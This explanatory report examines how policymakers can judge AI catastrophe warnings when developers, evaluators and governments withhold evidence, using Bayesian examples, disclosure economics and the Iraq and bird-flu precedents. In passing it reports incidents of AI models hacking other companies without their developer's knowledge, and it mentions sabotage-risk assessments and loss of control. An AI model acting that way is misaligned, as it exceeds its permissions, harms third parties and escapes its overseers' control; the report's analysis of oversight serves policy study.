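# Convincing policymakers of AI catastrophe risk when the key evidence is withheld

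## Who holds evidence of AI dangers back, and why

On 4 December 2026, the AI developer Anthropic told a British House of Commons committee that an outside evaluator's findings about the company's research were serious and that it broadly agreed with them. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, added in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not show the committee the evidence missing from the published version of the evaluator's report.

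In this report, "withheld evidence" means evidence that a speaker says exists but that all or most of the audience is not allowed to examine. Some of the most concrete evidence that AI could cause mass harm is withheld. Officials and legislators still have to decide what to do about the danger, often on the word of someone who has seen more of the evidence than they have.

AI catastrophe risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale. People may misuse a model to make a weapon or attack computer systems, or an AI system may act against its makers' wishes, which the field calls loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, covers both. It lists cyber offence and biological and chemical attacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside lesser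 problems such as bias and unreliable answers. Its successor grouped risks in a similar way, into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Systemic risks, which in the first edition included effects on jobs and privacy, are a separate subject.

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" over these models, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The usual explanation is that evidence on AI risk is slow to emerge. When somebody already has the evidence but withholds it, policymakers are nearly as badly off as if nobody had it. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding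 capabilities*, a summary of the 2026 edition, also notes that developers often keep key information proprietary.

### Forms of withholding

Classification is the strictest form of withholding. When a government classifies evidence, the law allows only people with a security clearance and a need to know to read it. In October 2002, members of the US Congress could read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons in a secure room before they voted on war, while the public had a shorter paper. Some people outside the agency that makes a classified claim can therefore read it, but they may not discuss it with a university scientist or with voters.

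In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, with five passages redacted and the reason for each given in a footnote. Only a developer's staff and the outsiders it chooses can see redacted material. Anthropic gave the full text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is based on it. Later that year, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on a private version of a report that the public could read only with redactions.

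A closed briefing is a presentation to officials or legislators that excludes the press and public, whether or not any of the material is classified. Researchers have used such briefings in Washington to show what a chatbot could contribute to a biological weapon. Attendees tend to see the demonstration once, in the order the presenter chose, and to leave without a copy that their own experts could examine.

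Test results may also stay unpublished. In January 2026 a British MP asked whether the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta for testing before their release. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government was slightly more forthcoming by December, when Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, wrote that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Neither minister listed the models tested or gave any results, which the testers know and the models' developers presumably know too.

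People who testify anonymously withhold their names and usually their documents as well. Warnings from unnamed staff at AI companies reached Congress in 2026. The journalist or congressional office that took such a statement may know who made it and can check that person's job. Everyone else has to guess how much access the speaker had to the evidence.

Evidence left out of a document entirely is harder to argue about than redacted evidence, because readers can't see that anything is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes no specific redactions at Anthropic's request, but the reviewers drew on a draft of an internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions, none of which the public has in full. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the company's August 2026 report moderately reassuring, but only on the presumption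 that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outside readers have to make a similar presumption about any document a developer writes about itself.

### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic has said in general terms that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Two other common reasons for withholding evidence are that it would reveal a flaw nobody has fixed yet and that a law forbids disclosure. It helps to distinguish these four reasons because they stop applying at different times and keep the evidence from different people.

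The risk of helping an attacker can last longer than the other reasons for withholding evidence. A test may show that a model gives real uplift, meaning that people do better at a harmful task with the model than with other tools such as a search engine. The transcript that proves this may also be a set of instructions for the task, which could help an attacker for as long as they work. An official with the right clearance could still read it without much added danger.

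An unrepaired flaw is a shorter-lived reason to withhold evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that British and American government testers looked for weaknesses in the company's protections against misuse, and that their work had already helped strengthen those protections. Once a repair is ready and people have installed it, most of the reason for secrecy is gone. Outsiders can then check whether a speaker who promised to publish later has done so.

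Unlike other reasons for withholding evidence, a legal ban may leave the speaker no choice. An official who shows a sceptic a classified test result without authority commits an offence, however good the cause, so the law fully explains the official's refusal. The government that classified the result can usually declassify it, so its refusal needs further explanation.

Another reason to withhold evidence is to keep it from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, quotes Anthropic's description of its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be commercial, since a method for faster progress is worth money to a rival. It could also be safety, since anyone who thinks AI already moves too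 fast to control would consider such a method hazardous, and might want it hidden even if no company stood to lose money. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), took the commercial reading in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and replied that a case against publication does not rule out showing a committee the material in confidence.

A listener who cannot see a withheld passage has no good way to tell which of these reasons applies, because the stated reason is itself a claim about what the passage contains. For example, Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as a matter of public safety. METR, which had the full text, found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that "public safety and operational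 security" would have described the fifth better. These errors were minor, but nobody without the full text could have caught them or a major one. A redaction that hid weak or embarrassing evidence would look the same, and a speaker is unlikely to give that as the reason.

METR's reviewers asked how wide the redactions were, whether the stated reasons held up, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In that case, the reviewers mostly found the redactions acceptable. They judged that disclosing the passages would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little about the risk, although Anthropic could have disclosed some information in one passage with little harm. The hidden material had no large influence on the reviewers' conclusions. In November, by contrast,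 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Readers know about this difference only because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended significantly on that material. Such a statement about what withheld evidence shows, made by someone who has seen it, is an attestation. How far an attestation should move a careful listener depends a good deal on who makes it.

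### The parties

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold most of the evidence because they train the models, keep the logs and work with unreleased systems. In most cases they also decide who else may see it. They have a reason to withhold alarming findings, which can lead to regulation, but also a reason to publish them, since they can advertise a powerful product.

The main government bodies that test frontier models are AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. They have knowledge that companies lack, and Anthropic names cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as examples. Their access to models can depend on the developer's consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for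 British testing, which is a reason to read general assurances about "the world's most capable models" with some care. Governments also withhold information themselves. The same article describes a letter in which organisations from the American left and right asked the Trump administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public.

Third-party evaluators belong to neither the AI companies nor the government. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to models and the credits to run them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. It also published what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no stake in the company they evaluate. But even an evaluator that owns no shares in a developer and takes no fee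 from it still depends on that developer for future access.

Sharing secrets with evaluators also carries a security risk, because every extra holder is another target. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had probed its systems in May, with one failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and called both incidents near-misses. A developer that hesitates to hand over its most dangerous findings may therefore have a legitimate security reason.

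Evaluators also keep some information private, because a developer that knows the test questions in advance can train a model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats the problem as symmetrical, since the model's owner and the evaluator each hold different information and may need to keep some of it private. The paper surveyed methods for secure evaluation and found that few of them account for the evaluator's need for privacy.

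Legislators write the laws and question the people who hold the evidence, but they often start with the least evidence themselves. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter from members of the US House to Anthropic about three incidents in which the company's models had hacked other companies without its knowledge. The members wrote that Anthropic had disclosed some information but had not yet released the logs. Legislators also receive attestations directly. METR's *Updates* list written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

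Sceptics ask what the withheld evidence would look like. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected when Anthropic declined to release a model, citing its danger. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf said the company gave no comparison with existing security tools and no rate of false alarms. Khlaaf added that holding the model back kept experts from validating the claims and served the company's image. Another commentator in the piece, Ajder, who was also judging from outside the company, thought the claims were substantial rather than theatre.

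Some insiders share part of the sceptics' complaint. Cotra (2026), an evaluator at METR, does not want the public to rely on METR's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should see the underlying evidence so that they don't have to trust evaluators to be right on hard scientific questions. If outsiders see only a verdict, they cannot tell whether the evaluator was rigorous or lenient. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will always leave out some of the evidence.

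### Why specific evidence is the hardest to share

The more specific the evidence of an AI danger, the more policymakers need to see it and the stronger the reason to hide it. Publishing a bare statement that a model could help someone build a weapon endangers nobody, but it gives a legislator almost nothing to check. A record of which steps the model helped with, how well and for whom would let an expert agree or object, but it is also what an attacker would most like to have. Similarly, the details that let a sceptic confirm a software flaw would let an intruder use it. In the research that Byrne's committee asked about, METR could publish its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but much of the material behind the estimate stayed hidden.

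Details that help experts judge the evidence do not always make it more dangerous to publish. The false-alarm rate that Khlaaf asked for would have let other experts judge the tool fairly well without showing an intruder any flaw. Error rates, comparisons with older tools and the number of people in a trial can all give precise information about the quality of the evidence while revealing little about the hazard. When a speaker withholds those as well, danger to the public is a much weaker explanation.

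## How far evidence they cannot see should move decision-makers

A policymaker who hears that secret tests show a serious danger knows only that someone claims the tests exist and show it. How much this claim should count depends on how likely the speaker would have been to make it if there were no danger.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, turns this into arithmetic. It works with odds, so that a probability of 5% becomes odds of 1 to 19:

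posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the danger is real before hearing the claim, and the posterior odds are those odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the claim is to be made if the danger is real than if it is not.

In an example with invented numbers, an official gives some AI danger a 5% chance of being real. A speaker with an interest in the matter, such as a product to advertise or a law to promote, would claim to have secret evidence 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Hearing the claim should therefore multiply the official's odds by the likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5. The odds go from 1:19 to 1.5:19, which raises the official's belief from 5% to about 7%.

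The strength of the hidden evidence barely affects this result. Even if the speaker made the claim every time the danger was real, the ratio would be only 100/60, because the speaker also makes the claim 60% of the time when the danger is not real. The official's belief would rise only to about 8%. If the official could read the evidence, they might see a test result that turns up 90% of the time when the danger is real and 2% of the time when it is not. That result has a ratio of 45 and would raise the official's belief from 5% to 70%.

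The existence of a secret document supporting a claim is also weak evidence for the claim. Intelligence agencies keep reports of every degree of reliability, including some that later reporting contradicted. An article in the Columbia Gorge News, whose author has experience of such files, argues that for nearly any serious allegation, a government almost certainly holds a report that seems to support it. If the report would exist whether or not the allegation was true, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Similarly, when an AI company runs thousands of tests on a model, a few transcripts will probably look alarming. An official who hears about one of them should ask how many tests came out the other way.

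### What a checker adds

Now suppose an independent checker reads the hidden evidence, and would endorse the claim 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. An endorsement is then 8 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the official's belief from 5% to about 30%. The checker is a little less likely than the speaker to confirm a real danger, but its endorsement is stronger evidence because it would rarely endorse a false claim.

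A speaker who controls the checking can destroy most of its value without anyone lying. The speaker could approach five equally good checkers, who work separately, and publish only one endorsement. If there is no danger, each checker has a 10% chance of endorsing the claim by mistake, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. The speaker might also be able to cut a checker's unfavourable report so that half the time it reads like an endorsement.

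| What the official hears | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interested speaker's claim | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| An independent checker's endorsement | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% |
| One endorsement, when the speaker asked five checkers | almost 100% | 41% | 2.4 | 11% |
| An endorsement, when the speaker can edit the report | 90% | 55% | 1.6 | 8% |

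The checkers in the second and last rows are equally competent, which is why it mattered that METR could disclose whether Anthropic's redactions had affected its findings. A checker with that right can warn readers when editing has changed the message.

An admission against the speaker's own interest is more credible, because the speaker has little reason to make it up. If a company would confess to a danger 30% of the time when it was real and 3% of the time when it was not, a confession would multiply the odds that the danger is real by 10. AI developers are hard to classify because they have motives both to admit danger and to deny it.

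Nobody has measured these rates for real speakers, so an official has to guess them from track records and motives. Officials also start from different priors, so two who hear the same briefing and judge the speaker the same way can still end up with very different estimates. The independent checker's endorsement would raise a prior of 30% to 77%, but a prior of 0.1% to only 0.8%.

### What to make of a refusal to show evidence

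Economists have studied what a listener should conclude when a speaker withholds evidence they could show. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that in some conditions a speaker gains nothing by staying silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains Milgrom's version, the "unraveling" argument, as it applies to firms.

Imagine five firms whose products are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it for free, but cannot fake it. If all five kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 60, so the firms at 100 and 80 would do better by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that a silent firm's product is worth at most 60, and they will pay only 40, the average of the remaining three. Now the firm at 60 gains by publishing. The price for silent firms then falls to 30, so the firm at 40 publishes as well. Only the worst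 firm is still silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is worth 20.

Someone warning of a danger gains by showing strong evidence, so on this argument an official should take a refusal to show it as a sign that it is weak. By the same reasoning, if a developer who wants to reassure people won't publish a safety test, the official should assume the test went badly. Real listeners may not be suspicious enough for this to work. In laboratory versions of the game, the players who receive messages trust silence too much, and senders with bad news often get away with hiding it. The receivers slowly improve if they find out after each round what information the sender had.

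The argument also depends on the listener knowing that the speaker has something to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's price but not harm its future earnings. In Dye's model, the audience cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

Suppose that half of all firms have never tested their products and cannot prove it, and that the tested firms are spread evenly over the five values. A silent firm is then quite likely to be an untested one with an average product, so buyers will pay about 51 for what it sells. The tested firms at 40 and 20 therefore do better by staying silent than by publishing. If only a tenth of firms were untested, the price for silent firms would drop to about 34, and only the tested firms at 20 would choose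 silence. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that buyers are wrong to treat every silence as bad news when some sellers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it.

Both arguments leave out secrets that are damaging to reveal. If publishing cost each of the original five firms 50, even the best would rather keep quiet, because it would be left with 50 out of 100 if it published and would get the average price of 60 if it didn't. With AI dangers, the most convincing evidence is often the most damaging to publish, so an official who takes every refusal to publish as a sign of weak evidence may be most wrong about the strongest evidence.

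Speakers may also stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants, which is where the CLS Blue Sky Blog article gets its title. A developer with an alarming test result, for example, has regulators, customers and investors all listening at once.

### Bluffers among honest speakers

Dye's reasoning also applies to speakers who have evidence but are not allowed to show it. Suppose 100 speakers all say they have strong evidence of a danger. Forty have it and publish it. Another 20 have it but cannot publish it because of a law or a real hazard to the public. The other 40 have weak evidence or none, and they give the same excuse as the 20. So only a third of the 60 speakers who tell an official "I can't show you" are honest. If honest speakers were always free to publish, the official could conclude that anyone who gave this excuse was bluffing.

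Officials can better judge who is honest, without seeing the evidence, by checking each speaker's reason for withholding it. Suppose 20 speakers are honest and 40 are bluffing. If all the honest speakers can name a law or hazard that really applies to them, but 35 of the bluffers cannot, the check leaves 25 speakers, 20 of them honest. The honest share rises from a third to 80%.

An honest speaker can usually show some evidence that the ban does not cover, such as error rates, and the unravelling argument applies in full to that evidence. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, proposed a similar division in 1976. He wrote that one could usually separate the "politically significant information needed for public decision making" from technical detail, which was generally what an adversary would value (quoted in Pfaff and Miller, 2021, *From a Whisper to a Shout*).

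### Talk that costs nothing

Speakers in the disclosure models can hide evidence but cannot forge it, whereas a bare statement about secret evidence may be false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. It is the founding paper on cheap talk, economists' term for statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and the listener cannot verify. In their model, the speaker knows the truth, the listener decides what to do, and the two want somewhat different outcomes.

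Suppose the danger is somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. An official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The speaker, who knows the level of danger, wants them 10 points stricter, and both dislike a large miss much more than a small one. The official can't rely on exact reports, because a speaker who expected to be taken at face value would report a danger of 30 as 40. If the official learned to subtract 10, the speaker would learn to add more.

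An official can still learn something from a rougher message. Suppose the speaker wants rules 10 points stricter than the official does, and can say only "low", for a danger below 30, or "high", for anything from 30 to 100. The official responds to "low" with a strictness of 15 and to "high" with 65, the middle of each range. A speaker who knows the danger is 20 wants a strictness of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so says "low". If the danger is 35, the speaker wants 45, which is closer to 65, and says "high". In both cases the speaker has no reason to lie. But if the speaker wants rules 25 or more points stricter than the official does, the official learns nothing even from these rough messages. So an official can get a rough warning from an adviser with slightly different aims, but should put little trust in a precise figure from that adviser when nobody can check it.

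Governments do pay attention to statements even when the speaker seems to give up nothing by making them. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements had more effect than public ones, which were noisier, and actions had more effect than either. The study measured what changed the Americans' minds, not whether they were right to change them. Giving more weight to actions does make sense, though, because bluffing with an action usually means giving up more than bluffing with words. A developer that gives up sales by holding back a model has likewise given policymakers more than a statement to go on, unless the publicity makes up for the loss.

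### How people react to secrets

The psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found that people think better of information if they believe it was secret. The psychologists called this the "secrecy heuristic" in The New York Times. Their paper, *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), reported three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making hypothetical policy recommendations.

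Schneier (2013), in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, quotes the researchers' account of the other two studies. In one, participants read two real policy papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on whether the United States should step in to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified. Most participants thought the paper with that label was more accurate and better reasoned.

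In the remaining experiment, participants read a real National Security Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some were told that it had been secret, and the rest that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's decisions to be wiser.

The effect was not large. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. Rating secret information higher may also be partly reasonable. One of the researchers' explanations is that secret information is sometimes better, and one of Schneier's readers objected that a document written for the public has been through "PR management". Because the labels were random, the experiments show that people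 gave them some weight, but not how much weight a label deserves in ordinary life. Participants could also read the documents, whereas an official who hears about withheld evidence can't check a good first impression against the text.

Professionals may have the same habit. Pfaff and Miller, who both taught at the US National Intelligence University, wrote that intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified sources to open ones, which sometimes makes their work less accurate. Their essay is an opinion piece, but it cites other work on the point.

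Survey experiments on foreign policy suggest that the public is fairly tolerant of secrecy. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three experiments on covert action and found that people cared more about how an operation turned out than about whether the government had hidden it. In *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), two experiments on nationally representative samples found that messages from anonymous officials could raise support for covert action more than messages with a name attached. People seemed to take the anonymous message as a sign that the operation was succeeding. But those messages were reassuring, and it isn't clear that people would respond as favorably to an anonymous warning about AI.

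The reason for secrecy matters too. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally disliked secret talks but minded them less when a government said it was protecting sensitive information. They were less forgiving if the purpose was to avoid criticism at home. A speaker who wants to avoid criticism therefore has an incentive to cite security instead.

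Secrecy can also make people doubt a true account. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 2,524 people recruited online, using documents about TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank, but a conspiracy theory blames a US Navy missile. One group received three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. A second group received the same documents with black boxes over blank space, so that they looked redacted but had lost no text. A control group read recipes.

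Among those who read the unredacted documents, 18% leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 24% of those who read the redacted versions and 26% of the control group. The fake redactions had removed most of the documents' effect. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, since both groups spent nearly five minutes reading. The redactions also had no stronger effect on people inclined to believe in conspiracies. In a second study, the researchers told readers that the redactions were for aviation safety and national security. Belief in the conspiracy was again higher with the redactions than without them, but this time even the redacted documents lowered it compared with the control group.

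These documents were meant to reassure. A suspicious reader of a redacted warning about AI could decide either that the developer is hiding something worse or that it has no real evidence.

So listeners can give hidden evidence too much weight or too little. In the earlier example, an official impressed by secrecy might trust the interested speaker as much as the independent checker, and move from 5% to 30% when 7% was right. Another official, put off by the secrecy, might ignore the independent checker and stay at 5% when 30% was right.

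### Acting on a small probability

Neither mistake does much harm unless it changes a decision, and some decisions don't depend on who is right. Suppose the danger, if real, would cause $100 billion of damage, and a precaution would prevent $10 billion of it. The precaution is worth $500 million to an official who thinks the danger is 5% likely, about $700 million at 7%, and about $3 billion at 30%.

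A $50 million precaution, such as extra testing staff, is worth buying at any of these probabilities, so the official can go ahead without deciding whether the speaker is bluffing. A $5 billion precaution is not worth buying at any of them, because justifying it would take a belief of 50%. The withheld evidence matters for measures in between, such as a $2 billion precaution, which the independent checker's endorsement would justify but the interested speaker's word alone would not. This also makes the evidence dilemma less severe, because policymakers can adopt cheap measures without waiting for proof.

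This reasoning can justify too much. A speaker can make the claimed harm as large as they like, and unless the listener's probability falls to match, the expected harm will eventually be large enough to justify any demand. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that paying still has the higher expected value.

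Governments have reasoned in a similar way. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US Vice President Dick Cheney argued after the attacks of September 2001 that even a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. The calculation above doesn't support treating the two alike, because it multiplies the harm by 1%. It would also have to count the damage that the response might do. An AI precaution can do damage too, for instance by keeping a tool that finds software flaws from the people who fix them.

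If officials act on every frightening claim, more people will make such claims when there is no danger, because the claims reliably bring money, attention or new laws. If the interested speaker's rate of false alarms rose from 60% to 90%, it would equal the speaker's rate of true alarms, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. An honest speaker with the same interests and no way to show the evidence could then no longer move a careful official.

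## Secret evidence in three earlier decisions: Iraq, bird flu and Ukraine

In 2002 the US government warned about Iraq's weapons, and in 2022 it warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. Both warnings relied on intelligence that it would not show the public, and only the second was right. Between those warnings, American biosecurity advisers had to decide whether scientists should publish bird flu research that might help someone start a pandemic.

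### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In early October 2002, US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. This was their joint judgement, set out in a National Intelligence Estimate. Four senators had asked for the estimate in September, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks without consulting outside experts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), a senior official defended leaving out the experts by saying that they would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held different views.

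The agencies classified the full estimate, which ran to about 90 pages. Three days after they finished it, the CIA published a much shorter white paper. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). They found that the white paper lacked the words "we judge" or "we assess" in five key findings, which turned opinions into statements of fact. Other differences also made the agencies look more certain or more united than they were:

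| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, though the agencies had "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Biological weapons | The agencies "judge" that Iraq has some and could deliver them in several ways | Iraq has some and could deliver them in several ways, "potentially against the US Homeland" |
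| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | Probably for spreading biological agents, in the view of most analysts |
| Aluminium tubes | For enriching uranium, in the view of most agencies, but the Energy Department thinks probably not | For enriching uranium, in the view of most specialists, though some think they are for conventional weapons |

The tubes were a major part of the nuclear case. In September 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney called them "irrefutable evidence" in a speech to Wyoming Republicans (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004, *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*). Yet the four agencies that weighed all kinds of intelligence had split two against two, and the doubters included the Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts. The "most agencies" cited in the classified text included two that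 collected intelligence but did not do this sort of analysis.

Officials gave the Senate committee reasons for the changes. The official in charge of the white paper had avoided "we" as a matter of style, because it was unclear whose name the paper would carry. Others said they never publish disagreements between agencies, in case the country concerned learns which innocent explanation would sound believable. That is a real security concern, but the policy hid the specialists' doubts, which would have helped an outside reader most. Some of the cuts made the white paper less frightening. For example, it left out a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

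Members of Congress could read the full text in person, under guard. OODA Loop (2004) quotes a Washington Post report that at most six senators, and only a few members of the House, got past the five-page summary. Twenty-two senators told The Hill in 2007 that they had read it all (*Few senators read Iraq NIE report*). A spokeswoman for the intelligence committee's chairman said there was no record of who had, but a former senior staffer was certain the number was below ten. Many senators had relied on staff memos and on top-secret briefings by cabinet members and the head of the CIA, where the secrecy heuristic would have made the speakers more persuasive.

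Wider reading of the full estimate might not have changed the vote. Senator Patrick Leahy said the estimate was enough to make him vote against war, but Senator Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, also doubts that more readers would have become sceptics, since even the State Department's dissenters saw signs of a limited nuclear effort. The dissents gave readers good grounds to doubt the nuclear claim, but few to doubt that Iraq had chemical weapons.

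Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee in 2002, asked more searching questions. He recalls in the St. Petersburg Times' *Rushing Past Warning Signs* that he asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, where the information came from. Tenet said it came mainly from Iraqi exiles, who in Graham's view had a selfish interest in an invasion. Graham then asked who in the US government had verified what they said, and Tenet said nobody had. Graham voted against the war. Tenet could answer both questions without naming a source, and Graham learned more about the quality of the evidence from his answers than the public did from the white paper.

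On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council and said that "solid sources" backed every statement. To try to ensure this, his team had removed or changed 28 of the 38 items that the State Department's own analysts had marked as weak or unsubstantiated in a draft. The speech still relied on four human sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main one was an Iraqi defector code-named Curve Ball.

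The only American intelligence official who had met Curve Ball before the war was a Defense Department employee working at the CIA. The day before the speech, this official emailed a manager to warn that Curve Ball might not be who he claimed to be, and that another of the four sources was a known fabricator. The manager replied that the war was going to happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", and nobody told Powell about the concerns. The manager later told the committee that they were old and that CIA analysts already knew about them.

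Secrecy had caused another check to fail. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice warning that the same source had fabricated information. An official who knew of the notice attended two meetings on the speech but did not make the connection, because the draft did not identify the source.

After the invasion, no stockpiles turned up. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it, although it thought those on missiles were reasonable. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their views on Iraq's weapons, and instead blamed poor analysis and "group think", in which analysts took ambiguous evidence as proof of what they already expected. A later Senate report found that some of the administration's inaccurate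 statements had not come from the agencies' judgements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

The British government published its own dossier in September 2002, which claimed that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. A committee under Lord Butler reviewed the British intelligence in 2004. It found that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (RFE/RL, 2004) and that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared as it did. It found no deliberate distortion, according to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004). The Chilcot inquiry also concluded, in 2016, that the government had presented the threat with a certainty that the evidence did not justify.

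So investigators on both sides of the Atlantic mostly described people who believed what they said. An official who judged a secret claim only by asking whether the speaker was lying would have missed these sincere mistakes. The false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule has to include honest mistakes as well as bluffs.

One British remedy was a box on the front page of each assessment setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the committee behind the dossier's assessments, told the Chilcot inquiry that assessments had carried this box since the Butler report (*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*). The White House released the key judgements of the American estimate in July 2003, but by April 2006 the government had officially declassified only 14 of the document's 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2006).

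### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus to the journals Science and Nature. Both teams had made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, considered the results an important warning because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. It also feared that someone could use the details to make a dangerous virus.

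The board first advised publishing the conclusions without the details that could enable misuse. Only a few people would know how the researchers had shown that a pandemic was possible. William Colby had proposed a similar division for intelligence in 1976.

Board members could read the full manuscripts. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 discussed further unpublished data, and the authors then revised their papers. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned the authors, saw unpublished data about the virus in nature and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

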